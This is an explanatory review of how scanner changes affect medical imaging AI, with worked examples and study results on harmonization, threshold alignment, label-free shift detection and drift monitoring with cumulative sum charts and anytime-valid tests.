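Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*, compared HACA3, ComBat and DeepHarmony on healthy volunteers who had two different types of MRI scan in one session on one machine. DeepHarmony is a network that learns from people scanned both ways. The researchers trained DeepHarmony and ComBat on 12 volunteers and tested all three methods on the other 27. HACA3 had already been trained on other data. The researchers also artificially shrank the hippocampus in one set of images to see whether each method would preserve a real change. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by its standard deviation, so a larger number means the shrinkage stands out more clearly.

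| Correction | Average difference in volume between the two scans | Effect size of the simulated shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.54 |
| ComBat | 6.2% | 1.90 |
| DeepHarmony | 3.6% | 3.33 |
| HACA3 | 1.5% | 5.69 |

Without any change of scan type, the effect size was 6.39, so HACA3 preserved most of the signal.

*Evaluation of neuroCombat and Deep Learning Harmonization for Multi-Site Magnetic Resonance Neuroimaging* (Scholten, McMaster and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite result using scans of 131 people aged 7 to 21, about half of whom had been exposed to alcohol before birth. The scans came from one machine in Calgary, before and after an upgrade, and another in Edmonton. Seven of the ten brain regions differed significantly between scanners. ComBat removed all seven differences, while HACA3 on its own removed none, perhaps because its developers had trained it only on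 adults.

The two results differ partly because of what each study tested. Scholten and colleagues tested whether the scanners still differed on average, and ComBat works by removing average differences. Lu and colleagues also checked whether each person got the same result from both scans. ComBat barely helped on that test. The average correlation between the two measurements was 0.82 both before and after correction, compared with 0.99 for HACA3. Correct averages may be enough for a researcher comparing groups, but not for a doctor who needs an accurate measurement for one patient.

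Scholten and colleagues also found a possible drawback to HACA3. In the uncorrected data, one region at the front of the brain was significantly smaller in the group exposed to alcohol. The difference remained significant after ComBat but not after HACA3. The estimated difference had shrunk by only about 8%, so most of the loss of significance probably came from added noise. Nobody knows the true difference, so the study can't show which method was right.

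Other recent work is more favourable to ComBat. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (2025) reports that ComBat reduced the variation between scanners in volunteers who had been scanned on several of them. In *Utility of Harmonisation for Fixel‐Based Metrics in Travelling Subjects* (2025), ComBat made changes related to Alzheimer's disease easier to detect, although that comparison included only 56 people.

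### When the scanner and the disease change together

If all the patients at site A had limited disease and all those at site B had advanced disease, the averages in the simulated example would be 8 and 14. Without the disease stage as an input, ComBat treats the whole difference of 6 as a scanner effect and lowers the average at site B to 8, which also removes the real difference of 2 between limited and advanced disease.

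Giving ComBat the stage doesn't help here, because the data show only that the scanner's shift and the effect of the disease add up to 6. A shift of 4 and a disease effect of 2 fit perfectly, but so do 6 and 0, or 1 and 5. More patients of the same kind would not separate the two causes, which statisticians call confounded.

This can easily happen when a hospital replaces a scanner between a patient's first and second visits. Lu and colleagues simulated this by using one type of scan before the hippocampus shrank and the other type afterwards. When they ran ComBat directly, it removed the shrinkage completely. When they first estimated the scanner effect from the 12 training volunteers, whose brains were the same in both scans, ComBat left the shrinkage visible. A dozen travelling volunteers can therefore be enough to separate the scanner effect from real shrinkage, which can't be done with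 ordinary patients' scans alone, even from thousands of patients.

Partial confounding is more common and harder to notice. Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, simulated two sites whose patients overlapped only partly in age. ComBat worked well when the measurement changed linearly with age. When the relationship was curved, it corrected too much or too little, sometimes leaving the sites as far apart as before. The researchers also compared 27 real collections of brain scans and found that in 242 of the 351 pairs, the people differed too much in age, sex or continent for a fair comparison. Their own method matches similar people and discards the rest, and it gives no answer when too few remain. That is better than making a correction the data can't support, but matching can only account for recorded characteristics.

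Some researchers have reached the same conclusion about their own data. *Nonlinear Lifespan Trajectories of Memory and Fluid Reasoning* (2025) did not use ComBat because one of its tasks had 595 scans from Philips machines and only 11 from GE. *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington's disease* (2026) had no volunteers who travelled between scanners, so it paired similar healthy people scanned on different machines. In five of the 16 pairs, the two people's ages differed by more than ten years, so some of the apparent scanner effect may have been ageing.

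### A threshold for each machine or version

ComBat adjusts tables of measurements, and a mammography model like Mia doesn't produce one. A clinic that can't change the images or the model can still change how it uses the score, most simply by setting a separate threshold for each software version, as Kheiron did in Grampian.

ComBat's formula can also convert a threshold from one measurement method to another. Orlhac and colleagues measured total tumour volume in 280 lymphoma patients in two ways. For the first method, the best cutoff for identifying patients with a poor outlook was 242 cm³. ComBat estimated that the second method's volumes were 0.61 times the first's, minus 28.64, which puts the equivalent cutoff at 119 cm³. They judged the conversion by Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and is 0 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one. The second method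 scored 0.18 with the old cutoff, 0.22 with the converted one and 0.23 with the best possible one, so the conversion achieved most of the small improvement available.

The Swiss mammography study also shows the limits of this approach, which can only offer the trade-offs that the model's ranking allows. When Blum and colleagues gave each make of machine its own threshold, the number of flagged mammograms fell by nearly a third, but at least twice as many cases would still have gone to a panel discussion as under the current system.

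A clinic also needs to recalculate its thresholds after every update. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a literature review, warns buyers that both the product's version and its calibration will change during a screening contract.

### Unsupervised Prediction Alignment

The London team reset its threshold by looking at the recall rate, without waiting for diagnoses. Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), the method that Roschewitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, extends this idea from a single threshold to the whole range of scores. "Unsupervised" means that it doesn't use labels. It has three steps:

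1. Collect scores from a reference set, for which the threshold is known to work, and from an alignment set of recent images from the changed scanner. For each set, work out what share of the scores falls below any given value.
2. Match the two sets by rank, so that the score with 90% of the new scores below it corresponds to the score with 90% of the reference scores below it. Draw straight lines between the matched points.
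3. Convert every later score from that scanner with the resulting map, and leave the threshold where it was.

For example, 90% of the reference scores might be below 0.30 and 95% below 0.40. After a software update, those cutoffs might rise to 0.42 and 0.60. The correction would then change a new score of 0.42 to 0.30. It would change a score of 0.51, halfway between 0.42 and 0.60, to 0.35. With a threshold of 0.30, the model would flag the top 10% of images, as it did before the update.

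The researchers tested UPA with a standard image-recognition network they trained themselves. They set the network's threshold on images from a Hologic machine and applied it to images from three makes that were new to it, using 1,000 cases for alignment and 2,500 others for evaluation. The table gives Youden's index, averaged over 500 repetitions.

| Make of machine | Before UPA | After UPA |
|---|---|---|
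| IMS Giotto (Hungary) | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens (UK) | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE (UK) | 0.644 | 0.640 |

The index more than doubled on one make, where the old threshold had been badly wrong, and hardly moved on the other two. But on all three makes, the balance between sensitivity and specificity had shifted substantially, and UPA largely restored it. This improvement may not change the index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a model with 85% and 75% gets the same 0.60 as a model with 80% for both. The balance still matters to a clinic because it chose its operating point for a reason.

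Unlike moving the threshold, UPA preserves the meaning of the scores, which is useful if a hospital also uses them to decide which patients to see first. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of cases with a score of 0.20 have the disease. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was 0.13 on the reference set, 0.29 on the shifted scores and 0.14 after alignment.

With 1,000 reference cases, about 250 recent cases were enough to restore the balance, and 500 gave nearly optimal results. Roschewitz and colleagues say that many screening sites collect 500 cases within days. But UPA needs a separate alignment for each scanner, and the five machines in Grampian averaged only about 310 screens a month each. At that rate, 250 cases take three and a half weeks and 500 take seven. UPA also can't correct for a change in the images until it has data from after the change. In a simulated software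 update, the researchers aligned each week's scores using scores from the previous two weeks, so the first week after the update got no useful correction.

### What alignment assumes

UPA changes the scores but keeps their order, so the AUC stays the same. If a new scanner makes the model worse at telling sick people from healthy ones, UPA can't reverse that loss. It could not have recovered the lung nodules that faded into the background on Soliman's 5 mm slices.

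The other assumption is that the disease is about as common as before. UPA makes the new scores match the old distribution whatever the reason for the change. If more people are ill, more people should have high scores, but UPA removes the increase as if the scanner had caused it.

Suppose a model detects pneumonia with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. The model flags 90 patients with pneumonia and 90 without it, or 18% of the total. In a bad winter, 300 of every 1,000 have pneumonia, and the model flags 270 patients with the disease and 70 without it, or 34%. This increase is correct, but automatic alignment would push the share of patients flagged back to 18%. With only 180 flags for 300 patients with pneumonia, sensitivity could be no higher than 60%, even if every flag were correct. The monitoring screen would still show a steady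 flag rate.

Breast screening is much less prone to this error. In the London deployment, about 0.8% of the women had cancer. If that figure doubled, the share of women the model flagged would rise by less than one percentage point, so alignment could erase only a small real change.

*Unsupervised Recalibration* (Ziegler and Czyż, 2019) makes the opposite assumption, that a shift in a model's predictions means the mix of cases has changed, and adjusts the predictions to fit the new mix. Given the same rise in scores, this method would raise the estimated risks, as if the disease had become more common, while UPA would lower them. Both methods use only the scores, which aren't enough to tell which correction is right.

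Identifying the cause of a shift requires other evidence. In Grampian, the update dates and the human readers' steady recall rate both suggested that the machines had caused it. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend monitoring patients' characteristics alongside the scores, and waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that a person can look for other causes. They advise against automatic correction if the cause remains unclear. If the new prevalence is known, the clinic can resample the reference set to match it before aligning the scores.

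## Can a harmful change be detected without the correct answers?

A clinic can't correct a shift until someone notices it. Labels would show that a model had become less accurate, but in screening many arrive years later. Images and model scores are available immediately, so most monitoring methods compare recent ones with older ones.

Such a comparison can show that something has changed, but not every change does harm. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, therefore propose two separate statistical tests. One checks whether the distribution of the data has changed, which requires no labels if the test covers only the model's inputs. The other checks whether a performance measure, such as accuracy, has fallen by more than the clinic's chosen tolerance, which does require labels. Much recent research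 tries to detect such a fall without labels.

### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test measures the gap between two sets of data and calculates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large. If that probability, the p-value, is below a chosen limit such as 0.05, the analyst reports a shift.

The analyst can compare pixels, a network's internal representations of the images, or the model's scores. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 brightness values, and tests on so many values at once tend to miss real differences. An internal representation is a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that a network computes from an image on the way to its answer. There may be only one or a few scores per image.

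For a single score, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is simple. It finds the value at which the share of images scoring lower differs most between the two sets. For longer lists of numbers, a popular choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) credits it to Gretton and colleagues and defines it as the largest difference in average value that any function from a certain class can produce between two distributions. Nobody has to try out the functions one by one, because the calculation reduces to comparing pairs of images:

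MMD² = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the new set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

A common measure of similarity is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between two images' lists of numbers. It is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones. The constant σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and analysts often set it to the median distance between all pairs, as *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes. With this measure, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

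Suppose the reference scores are 0.10 and 0.20 and the new ones are 0.40 and 0.50. The median distance between the four scores is 0.25. The similarity is 0.961 within each pair and averages 0.694 between the two pairs, so MMD² is 0.961 + 0.961 − 2 × 0.694, or 0.534.

To get a p-value, the analyst pools the data, splits them at random into two new sets, recalculates the MMD and repeats this many times. Four scores can be split into two pairs in only three ways. The actual split gives the largest MMD of the three, so a random split would produce an MMD that large one time in three. Four scores are therefore too few to establish a shift, however large the gap looks.

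### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection is a two-sample test on the model's outputs, so it works even if the product's internals are secret. The theory behind it concerns prevalence. If images of sick and healthy people look the same as before and only the number of sick people changes, then

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

This is why the share flagged in the pneumonia example rose from 18% to 34% in a bad winter. A change in prevalence always changes the share flagged unless the model flags sick and healthy people at the same rate (sensitivity equals 1 − specificity), which would make it useless.

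A new scanner breaks the assumption because its images look different. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested whether the method works anyway. They added noise, rotations and other changes to handwritten digits and small photographs, and sometimes removed some of the images from a category. The table shows the share of these shifts that each comparison detected, by the number of new images.

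| What the test compared | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| A compressed version of the image | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| The model's scores | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| The model's final decisions | 22% | 46% | 57% |

Scores worked best at every sample size, even though many of the shifts violated the theory's assumption. Scores also worked much better than final decisions. The recall rate that the London team monitored summarizes decisions, so a clinic that monitors only this rate ignores information it already has in the scores.

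Large shifts were much easier to detect than small ones, which the averages don't show. Tests on the scores detected just over half of the large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same share of the small ones.

Some of the shifts the researchers found did no harm. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The test detected the difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new images. The researchers also found a shift in the standard digit collection, where the sixes lean slightly further to the right in the training set than in the test set, but it made no practical difference.

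### COVID-19 and a flat AUC

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) tried these tests on a real change, using 239,235 chest X-rays taken from 2016 to 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, hazy patches in both lungs went from uncommon to frequent, and fewer patients came in with other diseases. Radiologists could easily see both changes.

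The researchers ran a classifier that looks for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. They repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one, using MMD on a compressed version of each image together with the classifier's outputs. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with some delay. The classifier's AUC, averaged over the findings, hardly changed.

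Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect a change in the data. That is right, but the flat AUC does not show whether the change mattered. The classifier may have continued to perform well. But the study could not measure how well it handled COVID-19, because the labels came from software that searched radiologists' reports for the same 14 findings, and COVID-19 was not one of them. The AUC also cannot show whether a threshold is still appropriate.

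The researchers also tried other performance measures in simulated shifts, including precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) and recall (another name for sensitivity). Averaged over the findings, these also responded less to the shifts than the data tests did. The measures for individual findings responded more but were very noisy.

Testing incoming data can help even a hospital that collects labels. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a model every month on 90 men and 10 women, to match its patients. Suppose the model is right for 95% of men and 80% of women, so the monthly check shows an accuracy of 93.5%. If the hospital's patients become 90% female, the true accuracy falls to 81.5%, but the check still shows 93.5%. A test on the incoming data could reveal that the sample no longer matches the patients.

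The main practical obstacle is the number of images needed. In one simulation, the researchers replaced a growing share of the new X-rays with X-rays of men. With 4,000 images in each set, the p-value fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40%. With 500 images, it never fell below 0.1, even at the maximum of 50%. Yet 500 images had been enough for COVID-19, so the number needed depends on the shift. A large radiology provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months.

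Sensitivity also depended on who the extra patients were. With 4,000 images, the test detected a change when 5% of the images were replaced with those of patients aged 18 to 35, but for patients over 65 it needed 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference. They did not test a change of scanner or correct for running the test many times, a problem control charts are designed to handle.

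### A detectable change with no effect

The COVID-19 study could not show whether the alarm mattered to the classifier. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, constructed a case where the answer is certain. They used two public chest X-ray models that share a design but learned from different hospitals' images. Each model turns an X-ray into a representation of 1,024 numbers, h, and its last layer then calculates 18 outputs as weighted sums of those numbers:

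z = Wh + b

Here W holds the weights and b is a constant for each output. Some changes to h cancel out in every sum. For example, a model with two internal numbers, p and q, might have a single output, 2p − q. If p is 3 and q is 1, the output is 5. If p rises to 4 and q to 3, the output is still 5. With 1,024 internal numbers and only 18 outputs, many such changes are possible.

Badea and colleagues calculated such a change for each model and applied it at three strengths to the representations of 2,000 X-rays, without altering the X-rays. None of the 18 outputs moved by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. An MMD test on the representations raised an alarm in all six cases, but the same kind of test on the five outputs under study raised none.

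The six alarms correctly detected a change in the representations, but no patient would have received a different result. The changes were also not unusually large, since ordinary alterations to the images produced MMD values in the same range.

A representation monitor can also miss changes. The one in this study used a 64-number summary of the representation, and it raised no alarm in six tests where the researchers placed the change outside that summary. In a follow-up with two other network designs, they changed the outputs at three strengths. The representation monitor missed all six changes, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones. So neither monitor is simply more sensitive than the other.

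The researchers also altered the X-rays themselves, applying ten kinds of change, such as brightness, blur and noise, at three strengths each, for a total of 30 conditions. Each test compared 200 altered images with 200 reference images. The representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of these tests and the output monitor in 52%. Both raised false alarms in 3% to 7% of tests on unaltered images, so a higher false alarm rate does not explain the gap. In a typical condition, about 87% of the change in the representation, measured by its squared size, was in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

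An alarm about representations therefore gives a hospital good reason to check the scanner's settings and software, but not enough reason to switch off the model. Badea and colleagues recommend recalibrating the model or going back to an older version only with evidence from the outputs or labels, or under a rule agreed in advance.

### Does a bigger change mean more harm?

The same study tested whether the size of a change could predict how much performance fell. The researchers fitted the relationship using one model's results on nine kinds of image change, then used it to predict how much the tenth kind would harm the other model's performance.

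The measures of harm include the Brier score and F1. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the disease is present and 0 if not. F1 combines sensitivity with precision at a fixed threshold. In the table, an error of 1 equals the error from always guessing the average harm in the other nine kinds, so a signal is useful only if its error is below 1.

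| Signal | Harm to Brier score | Harm to AUC | Harm to F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the average probabilities | 0.46 | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| MMD on the probabilities | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| MMD on the representations | 1.11 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

MMD on the representations best predicted harm to AUC and F1 but did not help predict harm to the Brier score. The best predictor of harm to the Brier score was much worse than guessing for AUC and F1.

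Part of this makes sense, because a uniform rise in the probabilities shifts the average and usually changes the Brier score, but not the AUC. It is more surprising that the average was the worst of the three for F1, which depends on a threshold, as did the problem in Grampian. The average ranked the image changes fairly well by harm on every measure, but it did not predict the amount of harm.

These rankings may not carry over to a hospital. The image changes were artificial, and both models had an AUC below the minimum of 0.75 that the researchers had set. They had also planned significance tests only for the Brier score, so the other columns are exploratory. The result about unchanged outputs is better supported because it follows from algebra, and it also held in the two other network designs, both with AUCs above 0.75.

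### Disagreement between plausible models

Other methods try to detect harm more directly by checking whether many models that fit the old data equally well give different answers on the new images. If they do, the old data do not determine which answer is right, and the deployed model's answers may be unreliable.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, turned this idea into a method called D3M. It has three steps:

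1. Train the model with a final layer that represents a range of plausible outputs for each image instead of a single one. The average over this range gives the model's answer.
2. Take a batch of old images that the model did not train on and draw many alternative sets of answers from the range. Record how often the most dissenting set differs from the model's own answers. Repeat this for many batches to learn how much disagreement is normal.
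3. Do the same with a batch of new images, and raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the old batches.

For example, if the most dissenting set normally differs on 4 to 9 of every 100 images, a batch in which it differs on 15 of every 100 would set off the alarm.

The researchers compared D3M with other methods on data where they knew performance had fallen. One dataset contains microscope images of lymph nodes from hospitals that stain and photograph their slides differently, a difference similar to a change of scanner. Another contains the records of heart patients at different hospitals. The table gives the share of trials in which each method detected the shift.

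| Method | Lymph nodes, 10 images | Lymph nodes, 50 images | Heart records, 10 patients | Heart records, 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |
| Detectron | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| D3M | 89% | 99% | 38% | 69% |

Detectron, an earlier method, also relies on disagreement. With ten lymph node images, both methods did far better than the two-sample tests, which suggests that a clinic might not have to wait for thousands of cases. Detectron needs the original training data and must train new models during monitoring. D3M avoids both, but its results were erratic, with a standard deviation between runs of 33 percentage points for 50 heart patients.

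Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days. They applied the model to later records in half-year blocks. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M correctly raised few alarms.

The mathematical guarantees assume that the correct answer for a given input has not changed. Annotation shift breaks this assumption by definition. A new scanner might also break it, because a bright, sharp edge that suggested a tumour on the old machine could be ordinary tissue on the new one. The alternative answers in D3M all depend on the same earlier layers of the network, so they could all be wrong together, with no extra disagreement to detect. This could happen after an update like Grampian's, although nobody has tested D3M on such a case.

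Nguyen and colleagues also prove that their method, D3M, can't reliably detect even a harmful shift if plausible models already disagree at least as much on the old data as on the new. The detection rate then stays close to the false alarm rate, and collecting more images doesn't help. The remedy is to start with a more accurate model, because fewer competing answers then fit the old data. D3M also has to be part of the model's design, so a hospital can't add it to a commercial product whose internals are secret.

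### A panel of independent models

However, a hospital can run other models alongside the product. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this at Stanford with an FDA-cleared product for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. They trained five networks for the same task on 18,370 labelled scans from a public collection. For each new scan, they counted how many of the five agreed with the product. A radiologist could use this number to decide how much to trust the product's result.

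They tested the panel on 2,919 scans, of which 45% showed a bleed.

| | All five agreed with the product | At least one disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Product was right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Product was wrong | 138 | 454 |
| Share of results that were wrong | 8.5% | 34.9% |

The panel's verdict was informative, since the product was wrong about four times as often when at least one network disagreed with it as when all five agreed. But in 138 cases the product was wrong and all five networks agreed with it. Judging from the study's totals, 117 of these were bleeds that the product and the whole panel had missed. Most of the 138 involved very faint bleeds, or features such as calcium deposits that look like blood.

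The method works best if the models make different mistakes. If each network's answer had been an independent coin toss, all five would have agreed with the product in about 3% of its errors, but they did so in 23%. The same scans are difficult for every network, and these five were also trained on the same images. Adding more networks would probably not solve this, since most of the benefit came from the first four or five. Fang and colleagues warn that a unanimous wrong answer could give doctors false confidence.

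These checks also raise false alarms. When the product reported no bleed, the researchers advised less confidence only if all five networks disagreed with it. They assumed that a radiologist would then always find the right answer, which is optimistic. If 30% of patients had a bleed, the extra checks improved accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms in 1.1% of cases. If 5% had one, the improvement was only 0.41%, and false alarms rose to 1.4%. When the product reported a bleed, the benefit outweighed the false alarms at every prevalence they tried. Rechecking clear results this way would probably be even less worthwhile in breast screening, where fewer than 1% of women have cancer.

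The panel needs no labels while it runs, but people must label thousands of scans to train it, and must do so again for each new task. In the original study, the benefit of more training data began to level off after about 10,000 scans. In the policy brief *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) put that point at roughly a quarter of the collection, or about 4,600 scans. They also found that the panel's performance differed by gender, age and race.

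The researchers judged individual scans and did not follow the product over time, but they suggest that a hospital could track the level of agreement from week to week and treat a sudden change as a sign of drift. This would work if a scanner update affected the product and the panel differently, but agreement would stay high if the update affected them all in the same way. This is plausible because the mammography models from Kheiron and Google both recalled unexpectedly many women on the same Hologic machine.

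### Estimating performance from the scores

The clinic can also estimate performance from the model's own scores. If the scores are well calibrated, 100 flagged patients with an average score of 0.60 should include about 60 who have the disease. The clinic can calculate this on the day of the scan, before anyone has a diagnosis.

This estimate can be wrong because a scanner can change the scores even when the patients are the same. If an update adds 0.10 to every score, the estimate for the same 100 patients rises to 70, although only 60 are ill, and the model would seem to have improved. Calibration did worsen on images from other machines in the prediction-alignment experiments.

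A more elaborate approach trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. Badea and colleagues describe a method by Amoukou and colleagues that uses labelled cases to learn how large a predicted error must be to matter. The method then monitors the share of new cases whose predicted error is above that threshold, with a guarantee on the rate of false alarms.

Badea and colleagues built a simplified version of the method for their two chest X-ray models. Its error model, which used the scores and measures of uncertainty derived from them, explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in error between images. It was no better than guessing at predicting harm to the Brier score, though it helped somewhat with AUC and F1. Badea and colleagues say this was not a fair test of the original method, because their error model was so weak.

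Still, the weakness may be hard to avoid. If a second model could reliably tell from the scores which answers were wrong, the developer could use that model to correct them. The approach also assumes that errors on the new images show the same signs as errors on the old ones, but a new scanner can change both the errors and their signs.

### Checking a few labels

A clinic can test whether a shift is harmful by labelling only some of its cases. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old images from new ones and picked out the images it most confidently identified as new. They then checked the original model's answers on those images against the correct labels. If the model did badly, they treated the shift as harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images.

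The selected images are the most unusual ones, so the model may be less accurate on them than it is overall, but they are a sensible place to look first. After a scanner update, a radiologist could read a few dozen in an afternoon and see whether the model was flagging normal tissue. Missed cancers are harder to find this way because the radiologist may not be able to see them yet either.

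## How can a slow decline be caught?

After a scanner update, a clinic knows when to ask a radiologist to check a few dozen images, but a slow decline has no single date to prompt a check. Patients get older, or a hospital replaces its machines one at a time, and each month's scores look much like the last month's. Comparing consecutive months then reveals almost nothing, even if the scores have changed a lot over three years.

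Most of the imaging failures described so far were sudden. The longer studies of slow decline cover models that use patient records instead of images. Guan and colleagues describe a nine-year study of seven models that predict acute kidney injury. The models kept ranking patients well, but their predicted risks gradually stopped matching the actual rates. By contrast, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports relatively minor gradual drift between 2016 and 2019 in an algorithm used across the US Veterans Health Administration.

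### Adding up small excesses

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until their total is too large to ignore. It belongs to statistical process control, a set of methods that engineers developed for factories. Researchers have applied a closely related method, the sequential probability ratio test, to death rates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions its use on past data from Bristol, where too many children died after heart surgery, and on deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of them.

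The chart for a rising recall rate is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is this month's recall rate, m is the baseline and k is an allowance for small excesses. The sum S starts at 0 and grows only when the rate is more than k above the baseline. It can't fall below 0, so a run of low months can't hide a later rise. The clinic investigates when S exceeds a limit, h.

Suppose a model's recall rate starts at 10% and rises by 0.25 percentage points a month, with no random variation. The clinic sets m at 10, k at 0.5 and h at 4.

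| Month | Recall rate | Rate minus 10.5 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.25% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.50% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 10.75% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 11.00% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 11.25% | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 11.50% | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 11.75% | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 12.00% | 1.50 | 5.25 |

The alarm comes in month 8, when the rate is 12%. A simpler rule that flags any month more than 3 percentage points above the baseline would not raise an alarm until month 13.

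A clinic also needs a second chart for falling rates, since a model that recalls fewer women may be missing cancers. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used both charts to track measures such as sensitivity in two mammography models. They simulated successive batches of mammograms and changed the share of women from one subgroup halfway through. They report that, with h set at four standard deviations, the charts quickly detected drift involving groups on which the models performed poorly. But the simulation had the correct label for every mammogram immediately, which no screening service has.

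### Fixed and renewed baselines

The chart works because m stays at 10. If the clinic instead used the average of the previous three months as its baseline, the rate would never be more than 0.5 points above it. That equals the allowance, so S would stay at 0 and the chart would show no problem even after three years, when the model would be recalling 19% of women.

A longer window helps. If the baseline were the average of the previous twelve months, the alarm would go off in month 9, only a month late. But any drift slower than about 0.9 points a year would still go undetected, so the recall rate could rise from 10% to 19% in ten years without setting off the alarm. Any renewed baseline will miss drift that is slow enough, while a fixed baseline will eventually catch any steady rise.

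A fixed baseline can also go out of date for good reasons, such as a planned change in which patients the hospital scans. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise at Mayo Clinic, which runs 17 imaging algorithms of its own. The team bases its limits for the number of scans each algorithm processes on earlier calendar years. It bases its limits for scanner settings and patients' characteristics on the data used to develop the algorithm, and may update these limits once the algorithm has performed adequately under the new conditions. This is safer than updating them automatically because someone has to produce evidence first. A hospital could still approve a long series of small declines this way, so it should also keep the original reference set and periodically compare against it.

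The baseline should come from the hospital's own patients. *Real World Performance Evaluation* (2025) found that a commercial product for detecting bleeding in the skull had only moderate sensitivity in routine use, although its FDA clearance listed 93.6%. A chart with 93.6% as its baseline would raise an alarm almost at once, because the gap between that figure and the product's sensitivity in routine use had been there from the start.

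### Noise and repeated testing

Real recall rates vary by chance. At 310 screens a month, the average for one of the Grampian machines, the monthly recall rate has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points if the true rate is 10%. With the same k and h, a chart for a stable model would raise a false alarm roughly every two years. A service with five machines and a chart for each would have a false alarm every five or six months. Noise also narrows the gap between the two rules, because one unlucky month can push the recall rate over the simple rule's limit well before month 13.

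Raising k or h reduces false alarms but delays real ones. Pooling the data from all five machines cuts the standard deviation to about 0.8 points and makes false alarms very rare. But if only one machine drifts, the pooled rate moves a fifth as much as that machine's own rate.

Repeating an ordinary significance test creates a similar problem. A test with a threshold of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. A clinic that runs it on fresh data every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year and 84% in three years. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a fixed-sample test repeated without end will eventually raise a false alarm about a stable model. Using a stricter threshold for each successive test can correct this, but it makes real changes much harder to detect.

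Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed a test that stays valid however often anyone looks at it. Statisticians call such tests anytime-valid. It has three steps:

1. Estimate the model's error rate on labelled reference cases and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
2. As new labels arrive, calculate a lower limit for the error rate since deployment. This limit has to hold at every point in time at once, so it is more cautious than an ordinary one.
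3. Raise an alarm when the lower limit is above the upper limit plus a tolerance chosen in advance.

In one of their simulations, 1,000 reference cases put the upper limit about 2.5 points above the measured error rate, and the tolerance added another 5. A model that was wrong on 10% of its reference cases would therefore set off the alarm only once new data established an error rate above 17.5%. The test is designed not to raise an alarm for harmless shifts. When the researchers altered handwritten digits in three ways, only moving the digit within the picture consistently raised an alarm, although that change looks like the mildest of the three to a person.

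*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) bases its test on a bet, which shows why repeated checking does no harm. A gambler who doubts the claim that a model is wrong at most 10% of the time starts with £1. Every wrong answer multiplies the money by 1.9, and every right answer multiplies it by 0.9. If the model is wrong exactly 10% of the time, the gambler breaks even on average, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the gambler plays. A clinic can therefore check the balance daily, raise the alarm at £20, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the model's whole life.

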